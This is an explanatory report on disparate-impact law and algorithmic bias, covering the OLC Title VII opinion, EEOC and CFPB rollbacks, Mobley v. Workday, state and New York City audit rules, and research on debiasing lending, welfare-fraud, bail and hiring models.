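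The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the effects test from its regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a change in force since July 2026. The bureau is therefore unlikely to act against a lender whose model refuses 30% of Black applicants and 10% of white ones, unless the lender used race or deliberately chose a stand-in for it. Mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court allowed such claims in 2015, but that Act does not cover ordinary car loans or credit cards.

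### The argument that the test makes employers decide by race

*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (9 June 2026), by the Office of Legal Counsel, is the fullest statement of the government's case. The Office, part of the Justice Department, advises the executive branch on the law. It argues that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. In its view, nearly every job requirement affects some group unequally, so an employer who is liable for such effects will track its results by race and change its practices to alter them. The Office regards those changes as decisions based on race. It concludes that the government may not push employers to make them, because the government itself may not discriminate by race.

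The Office's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for firefighters. On the lieutenant exam, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and firefighters who had done well sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them, holding that the city had treated them worse because of race and could have done so only with a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise be liable.

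The Office concedes that the city had no such basis, so the liability it feared was not real. The Office thinks this makes the pressure look worse, because employers will act on race even when they would not have been liable. But the Court also wrote in *Ricci* that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. On that reading, a firm could drop a coarse feature from a model before anyone applies. The Office is stricter and treats even a neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance.

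To avoid declaring part of Title VII unconstitutional, the Office reads all three steps narrowly.

| Step | The 1991 Act, as usually read | The Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A particular practice produces the gap | The applicant must also rule out outside factors and other practices, starting with the complaint itself |
| Justification | The employer proves job-relatedness and business necessity | Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements are presumptively job-related, and a rational or helpful practice is enough |
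| Alternative | Another practice meets the employer's legitimate needs with a smaller gap | The alternative must be equally effective, including on cost, and the applicant loses if this is reasonably debatable |

On this reading, the test only uncovers practices that were probably intended to discriminate. The best support for this reading is *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court limited a voting-law ban on discriminatory results to cases that give rise to a strong inference of intentional discrimination. The Court could limit Title VII in the same way.

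The Office's position is harder to reconcile with the statute. The Office lists high school graduation among the requirements it presumes to be job-related, yet this is one of the two requirements that the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office answers that there was a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, given the segregated jobs and the date the tests began. That may well be true, but the Court decided the case on the premise that the company had no such intent. The Office also takes the phrase "equally effective" from *Wards Cove*, which quoted it from an earlier opinion that only four justices had joined. But in 1991 Congress required this step of the test to follow the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before *Wards Cove* was decided.

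Civil rights groups object that applicants can rarely prove intent when the bias is hidden in a model. Nothing suggests that the developer of the health score that was trained on cost wanted Black patients to get less care. If an employer likewise chose its label for convenience, a court looking for signs of intent would probably find none, and "rational" is a fair description of the choice. Even if a better label existed, the employer could dispute the cost of collecting it, and under the Office's reading that dispute alone would defeat the claim.

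The Office has a point about incentives, since adjusting the results is the easiest way to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The 1991 Act already forbids the crudest form of adjustment, setting different test cut-offs for applicants of different races. Narrowing the whole doctrine goes much further, because it also protects employers who have never checked whether their label is biased.

The opinion guides federal agencies but does not change Title VII or anyone's right to sue under it. Judges may find it persuasive or ignore it. It leaves out claims about age, because courts applying the Constitution review age distinctions less strictly than racial ones. It also states that disparate-impact law protects majority groups, so a white or male applicant could bring a claim over one of the language models that favoured Black or female candidates in the hiring audits.

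### The employment commission since the opinion

The opinion answered a question from Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The Commission has since begun to give up its own means of detecting unequal effects. On 21 July 2026 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the reports in which employers count their staff by race, sex and type of job. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that companies with at least 100 employees have had to file these since 1966. Lucas said the reports "may encourage employers to engage in discrimination". Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democrat on the Commission, said that ending them would cripple its ability to protect workers.

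Such reports count employees, not applicants, so the Commission cannot calculate a selection rate from them, but it can use them to decide where to investigate. The EEOC (2026) published the proposal on 23 July, and the law firm Seyfarth points out that the duty to report continues until the Commission adopts a final rule.

On 28 October the EEOC also rescinded its 2012 guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records in hiring, with immediate effect. The guidance had warned employers that screening out everyone with a record could have a disparate impact. Employers may keep any lawful practice they adopted because of the guidance, and the decision does not make a blanket ban on people with records lawful.

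The Commission will probably rescind the 1978 guidelines next, including their four-fifths rule. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Commission has sent the rescission to the White House for review. The federal regulatory agenda projected final action for November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. When National Law Review described the plan, it found no final rule, and it quoted the Commission's statement that other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. If the Commission withdraws them, litigants will still be able to use the four-fifths calculation as evidence in private lawsuits, but employers will lose official guidance on how to check a test for disparate impact.

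### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit that began in February 2023 may settle how much of this matters for hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and that all of them rejected him, some within hours. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, describes the claim that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces and so may reproduce their biases. Workday disputes this and says that its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

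A hundred rejections prove little about any group, because most applications fail. A Workday witness said that its system handled more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. The plaintiffs also argue that Morehouse College, a historically Black institution on Mobley's résumé, could have revealed his race. That is possible, but a proxy for race can help an applicant as well as hurt one, and the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured Morehouse graduates.

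Workday did not employ Mobley or consider doing so. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that he sued it as an "agent" of the employers, which Title VII includes in its definition of an employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case proceed on that theory because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had given Workday part of the job of screening out applicants. She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case survives only because the law also covers discriminatory effects.

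The EEOC had supported Mobley at that stage. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that the Commission relied on its own guidance on hiring algorithms, which it later deleted.

The most advanced claim concerns age and rests on a separate statute, the Age Discrimination in Employment Act. On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action that applicants over 40 may choose to join. Under the order, the Northern District of California's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Workday can still argue later that the applicants' situations are too different for a joint case. In January 2026 Workday tried to end the claim by arguing that the age statute protects employees, but not applicants, against disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts have read it that way. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to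 let Workday appeal before the end of the case, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A higher court may still side with Workday, since the appeals courts that ruled for employers did so with all their judges sitting.

On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to order Workday to give the plaintiffs the results of its bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege covered the data because the company's lawyers had curated it. The rule may encourage companies to test frankly, but it also keeps some of the most useful evidence from plaintiffs, who have to prove a disparity.

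On 22 June Lin allowed new claims under California's employment discrimination law. She held that Workday could be directly liable for what it did on employers' behalf, whether or not the employers were liable, and that applicants outside California could sue because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its headquarters in the state. *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, by the same three lawyers, adds that she let one plaintiff argue that employment gaps for medical leave were a proxy for disability. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

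In September the plaintiffs asked Judge Lin to certify classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday replied on 10 November with two filings, which Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises. Workday asked her to refuse the classes, which it says would include millions of applicants to hundreds of employers. It also asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It argues that for most of those members there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened them. Two companies built the three features in dispute on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on.

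Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Equal rejection rates in the two groups would be good evidence for Workday, but rates can't be calculated from a list of failures reported by people who joined a lawsuit. The lack of age data is a more serious problem for the plaintiffs. Their expert did not analyse age because the records they obtained do not contain it, and without it they can't complete even the first step of the test. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027 and has not decided whether the software discriminated against anybody.

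### States and New York City

The June ruling in *Mobley* shows why state law matters more as federal agencies withdraw. States can keep their own disparate-impact rules, but the National Association of Realtors notes that the 2025 order directed the attorney general to determine whether federal law overrides them.

New Jersey adopted detailed rules in December 2025 that apply the disparate-impact test to employment, housing and lending, including decisions by automated tools. A borrower there may have a claim that the federal bureau would no longer pursue. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, require employers to keep the relevant data for four years and make anti-bias testing, or its absence, relevant to a claim. This gives employers a reason to test, though a firm that uses its results in its defense will find it hard to keep them privileged.

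Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or to use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic. The zip code ban is easy to understand and check, but many other variables can also serve as proxies, as in the earlier lending example.

*AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim. Colorado has moved in the other direction. Its 2024 AI Act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but after repeated disputes and a delay, the legislature replaced it before those duties applied. The new law, SB 26-189, is due to take effect in January 2027.

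New York City has the longest experience of mandatory audits. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers who use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor calculate selection rates by race and sex, and must publish the ratios between those rates. The calculation is the same as for the four-fifths rule, but the law sets no minimum. An employer with a ratio of 0.5 can publish it and keep using the tool, though someone could still sue under Title VII. The audits need not cover age or disability, so most people in the *Mobley* collective would have learned nothing about their claim from the audits.

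*Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants. Some of the other employers may not have been breaking the law, which covers only tools that largely replace human judgement. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools do this, and those with bad ratios have an obvious reason to decide that they do not.

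Mills gives the maximum penalty as $1,500 per violation per day, but it deters companies only if someone looks for violations. In December 2025 the state comptroller published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

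## Correcting a model, and comparing it with human decisions

An employer in New York that has to publish a ratio of 0.5 may want to improve it. The best repair is often better data, such as a label that records illness instead of cost. An institution without better data can still change the old records, the training or the finished scores.

### Reweighting and relabelling the records

In *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification Without Discrimination* (2012), the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders make some records count for more than others in training:

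weight = (group's share of records × outcome's share of records) ÷ share of records with both

The top line is how common the combination would be if the outcome did not depend on the group. Suppose the bank has 100 records for each group. Its officers approved 70% of Greens and 50% of Blues, although both groups were equally likely to repay.

| Records | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
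| Approved Greens | 70 | (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 0.35 = 0.86 | 60 |
| Refused Greens | 30 | (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ 0.15 = 1.33 | 40 |
| Approved Blues | 50 | (0.5 × 0.6) ÷ 0.25 = 1.20 | 60 |
| Refused Blues | 50 | (0.5 × 0.4) ÷ 0.25 = 0.80 | 40 |

Both groups now have a weighted approval rate of 60%, so the postcode no longer helps to predict approval, and a model trained on it predicts a 60% chance of approval for everyone. The bank needs to know whether each past applicant was Green or Blue, but it doesn't need to know this about new applicants.

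Kamiran and Calders also describe changing the labels. This bank would relabel ten refused Blues as approved and ten approved Greens as refused, choosing the people whose scores from a preliminary model are closest to the borderline.

Both methods treat the whole gap in past approvals as bias, which is correct here only because it is a premise of the example. If Greens really did repay more often, equal approval rates would overcorrect, and we couldn't tell by how much from the old approvals. Isley and colleagues likewise criticize reweighting in general for relying on strong assumptions about how the bias got into the labels. The effect on accuracy is also hard to judge, because the corrected model will agree with the loan officers less often but may predict repayment better.

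### Changing the training or the cut-off

A developer can instead tell the training software to care about the gap between groups:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + *k* × gap between groups

A larger *k* narrows the gap but increases prediction errors. In a variant called adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and the first is penalised when the prediction is correct. The lender Upstart says in *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* that it uses this method.

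The developer has to choose which gap between groups to reduce. If it is a gap in error rates, biased labels distort this correction too. The finished model doesn't need data on anyone's group, but it may use proxies for group to close the gap. Lipton, McAuley and Chouldechova (2018) simulated an employer whose corrected model favored long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. Caro and Gillis (2024) add that narrowing the gap in lending outcomes can make matters worse if it leads to noisy, inaccurate decisions about the most vulnerable borrowers. They suggest that regulators consider both the gap in outcomes and the accuracy of decisions.

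The simplest correction keeps the model unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. In the earlier example, a bank that breaks even at a 10% risk of default but accepts Blues up to 12% expects to lose at most £200 on each extra loan. To justify 12% rather than 11% or 15%, the bank would need to know how much its scores overstate Blues' risk, or defend the difference as help for the group. It also has to use group membership in every decision, which makes this the correction most open to legal challenge.

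Meursault and co-authors tested a version that sets cut-offs by neighbourhood income instead. It narrowed the gaps between poorer and richer areas, but approved more people who later defaulted. Combining this version with a more sophisticated model improved the trade-off.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A bank can sometimes narrow the gap between groups without losing accuracy. Suppose two models each misjudge 100 of 1,000 applicants. One model's errors include 40 wrongly refused Blues, and the other's include only 15. A bank that checked only accuracy could have picked either. Researchers call the existence of such equally accurate but different models "model multiplicity". *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) infers from it that nearly every model with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, and that firms should have to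 search for it.

The easiest way to search for a less discriminatory model is to train the same kind of model again. Training involves random choices, such as which records to hold back for testing, so each run gives a slightly different result. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trained about 4 million models on public data about income, employment and mortgages. The difference in selection rates between groups often varied by about 20% from the best model to the worst, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5%. After about 60 models, each new one improved the best result by only hundredths of a percent.

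They also derived a rule for when to stop. A firm can end its search once:

value of a smaller gap × expected reduction from one more model ≤ cost of training it

The firm doesn't know the expected reduction, so the rule uses an upper limit on it, which falls as more models fail to beat the best one so far. A firm could show the calculation to a court. The 20% spread is probably wider than it would be in real lending, because each model learned from a sample of at most 3,000 records, and models trained on real lenders' far larger files should vary less.

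Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, searched more systematically. Their software searches all linear models (those that add up weighted features) for the one with the smallest gap that neither refuses more good payers nor approves more defaulters than the lender's model, though some tests allowed a small increase. It can also prove that no such model exists. It found an alternative in all 18 audits, on three public datasets, and 15 of the improvements held up on new data. In the best-known case, the rate at which good payers were wrongly refused differed by 13.9 percentage points between people with thin credit files and others, and the alternative cut this to 3.3 points. That reduction was measured on the data used for the search, and a thin file is not itself a protected characteristic.

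Reductions in the gap between groups can shrink or vanish when a model is used on new applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024, *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*) retrained models 100 times, chose the one with the smallest gap and tested it on new records. On US income data, the gap fell by 4.5 percentage points for one type of model, 1.7 for another and 1.0 for a third. The third also became slightly more useful to the firm. On 1,000 German credit records, they found no significant improvement.

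The same paper examines how far a gap is unavoidable. Suppose 60 of 100 Greens and 40 of 100 Blues will repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people and has a gap of 20 points. To close it, the bank must refuse 20 Greens who would repay or accept 20 Blues who wouldn't, making 20 mistakes in 200 decisions. Closing the gap therefore has to reduce accuracy only if the model is right more than 90% of the time. Below that, a model with equal accuracy and no gap is possible in principle, though the available features may not be good enough to build it.

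Laufer and colleagues also prove that finding the least discriminatory model can take an impractical amount of computing, even for a firm with perfect information about its applicants, though such a firm can feasibly come close. A bigger problem for courts is that someone with the old records can nearly always construct a model that looks better on those records, if only by memorising the outcomes. The researchers conclude that judges will have to ask whether a proposed alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants. Selective labels add to the difficulty, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) offers a statistical test for whether an alternative exists when they are present.

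### What lenders do

American lenders have run such searches for years, mostly with cruder tools. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Most of those who described a search said their firms removed one feature at a time and retrained the model. FinRegLab's *Summary of Disparate Impact Usability Results* found that dropping the features blamed for a gap does not produce less discriminatory models, as one would expect when many other features carry the same information. A few firms in the interview study built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest whose performance was within 1–2% of the best.

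Many would accept no loss of performance. One interviewee described modellers who argued that "a .000001 change in the AUC is meaningfully different" (AUC measures how well a model ranks people by risk). Another pointed out that firms let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. Fear of using protected data also makes models harder to correct. Several lenders let only a separate compliance team see customers' estimated race, so engineers would hear that their model had failed without learning why.

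One institution rated a model as low risk if its predictions didn't widen the historical gap in default rates, so the past was both the source of the data and the standard for judging the model. Interviewees said they did this work mainly because regulators examined them regularly. Since then, the federal consumer finance bureau has dropped the effects test from its credit rules, so institutions may do less of this work.

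### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took more precautions than almost any other public body whose fraud model outsiders have examined. From 2019 it developed Smart Check to replace caseworkers in choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 features, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality, age and postcode. It was an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how each feature affects a score.

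The city commissioned outside reviews and assessed the effects on privacy and human rights. It also consulted a council of 15 welfare recipients and advocates, who persuaded the city to drop some features but still wanted the project stopped. They argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, states that an employee would check every flag and that the algorithm would never decide a claim.

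Before using its welfare fraud model on live cases, Amsterdam ran it on about eleven months of past applications. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first version's results.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
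| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city had chosen the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was about 30% harsher on people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as harsh on people with a non-Western nationality as on Westerners. By the measure in the last row, it was harsher on Dutch nationals. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

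The city then reweighted the training records by nationality, much as Kamiran and Calders propose. It gave more weight to Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose files had been in order, and less weight to the rest. The difference in wrongful flags almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The model also became less fair to parents, a group the city had not checked.

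In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than before and was hardly any better than caseworkers at finding real problems. The bias had also reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others.

Lighthouse Reports can explain only part of this. More than half of the training records were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged about 7% of the welfare population, so the cut-off was probably too low for real applicants. That explains why the model flagged too many people, but not why it changed who was flagged. The trial was small, so chance may have contributed. The journalists had to rely on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city couldn't fully reproduce its own earlier results.

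The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible, ended the pilot in November 2023. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants. Screening went back to the caseworkers, whose bias nobody had tried to correct. A promised report on that bias has been delayed several times. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that evidence on how such systems behave in use remains limited, so it is hard to say whether Amsterdam's result was unusually bad.

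### Bail decisions in New York

The strongest evidence that a model could outperform the people it replaces comes from bail decisions. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, used records of more than 750,000 New York City defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges had to estimate whether each defendant would return to court, and the researchers trained a model to predict this from the charge, criminal record and age, without using race.

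The researchers got round the problem of selective labels by using differences in how strict judges were. Courts assign cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 15 fail to return to court. A strict judge releases 80, and 13 fail to return. The model can start from the lenient judge's 90, whose outcomes are known, and pick ten more to jail. If only nine of the remaining 80 fail to return, it has done better than the strict judge. In the real data, the model could match the stricter judges' results while jailing about half as many extra people.

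The researchers then estimated that letting the model rank every defendant would reduce failures to appear by 24.7% with the same number in jail, or reduce the jail population by 41.9% with no more failures to appear. These estimates are less certain because they assume that jailed defendants resemble released ones with the same recorded details.

Black people made up 48.8% of defendants and 57.3% of those the judges jailed. Without correction, the model would have raised their share of those jailed to 59.8%. Constraining it to the same jailing rate for every racial group lowered that share to 48.8%, and failures to appear still fell by 23.0%. So the correction preserved almost all of the reduction in failures to appear, though a court would have to consider race to apply it.

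Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, built a similar model for New York, but theirs recommended release 8 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants who were equally likely to misbehave before trial. They had found the same kind of disparity among the city's judges. Their measure compares people by what they would go on to do, so it is open to the objection that error rates can differ even when the same standard is applied to everyone.

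### What judges do with a score

The New York study compares judges with a model that decides alone, but courts give the score to a judge, who makes the decision. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider such a score. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that releases rose only slightly, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright (2019) found that Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation to be lenient more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar moderate scores. In Allegheny County, by contrast, the screeners' judgement narrowed the racial gap.

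Overriding a score isn't always a mistake. Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia, where judges gave young offenders lighter sentences than their risk scores indicated. Youth predicts reoffending, but judges have long treated it as a reason for leniency. Counting every such choice as a bad forecast exaggerates how poorly judges predict. The New York results may have this problem, although bail law there required judges to consider only the risk of flight.

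Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better and were fairer. By contrast, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, showing judges a risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and following the score alone would generally have been worse. The Wisconsin score was a simple points system, much cruder than the New York model, so both results may be right. The trial is better evidence about the tools courts actually have.

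### A field experiment in hiring

Cowgill's *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* tested a model that had learned from a company's past résumé screening. For real white-collar vacancies, the candidates it picked were 14% more likely to pass their interviews and get an offer than those picked by people, and were more productive once hired. The gains came mainly from applicants whom the company's past screeners had tended to undervalue, such as those without referrals or from less prestigious universities.

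Cowgill attributes this to inconsistency among the screeners. They sometimes interviewed such candidates anyway, and the interviews showed how good the candidates were. Noise in human decisions can therefore help a model avoid reproducing human bias, but if the prejudice is uniform, the model has no evidence from which to correct it.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, found a limit to this at another large firm. Compared with the firm's recruiters, an ordinary model would have chosen candidates who were more likely to be hired, but far fewer who were Black or Hispanic. A version that gave extra credit to applicants about whom the firm knew little did better than the recruiters on both measures. Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an AI or a human interviewer. The AI's interviews led to 12% more job offers, but people still made the decisions,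 so this is evidence about interviewing and not about a model's judgement.

### Which is easier to repair?

Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist who worked on both the New York bail study and the study of the health score trained on cost, argued in 2019 that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people. He had also helped run the experiment that sent employers invented résumés with typically Black and White names. Sending them out took months, and the results could show only that employers as a group discriminated, because nobody can rerun a recruiter's decisions with one detail changed. With the health score, the team could examine every patient's result, find the cause of the bias and test a new label.

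This is a good argument where investigators have the records, as Collier did at St George's. Obermeyer's team had a hospital's data, and the developer cooperated. But COMPAS's formula is secret, and Workday has kept its bias tests from the people suing it. The argument also depends on being able to correct bias once it is detected. Amsterdam had full access to its model and corrected it by a standard method, but still couldn't explain what went wrong in the live trial.

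When a vendor corrects a model, the correction reaches everyone the model scores, but so does any error in the model. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant one time in five. The chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million if their mistakes are independent, but one in five if they all use the same model with the same cut-off.
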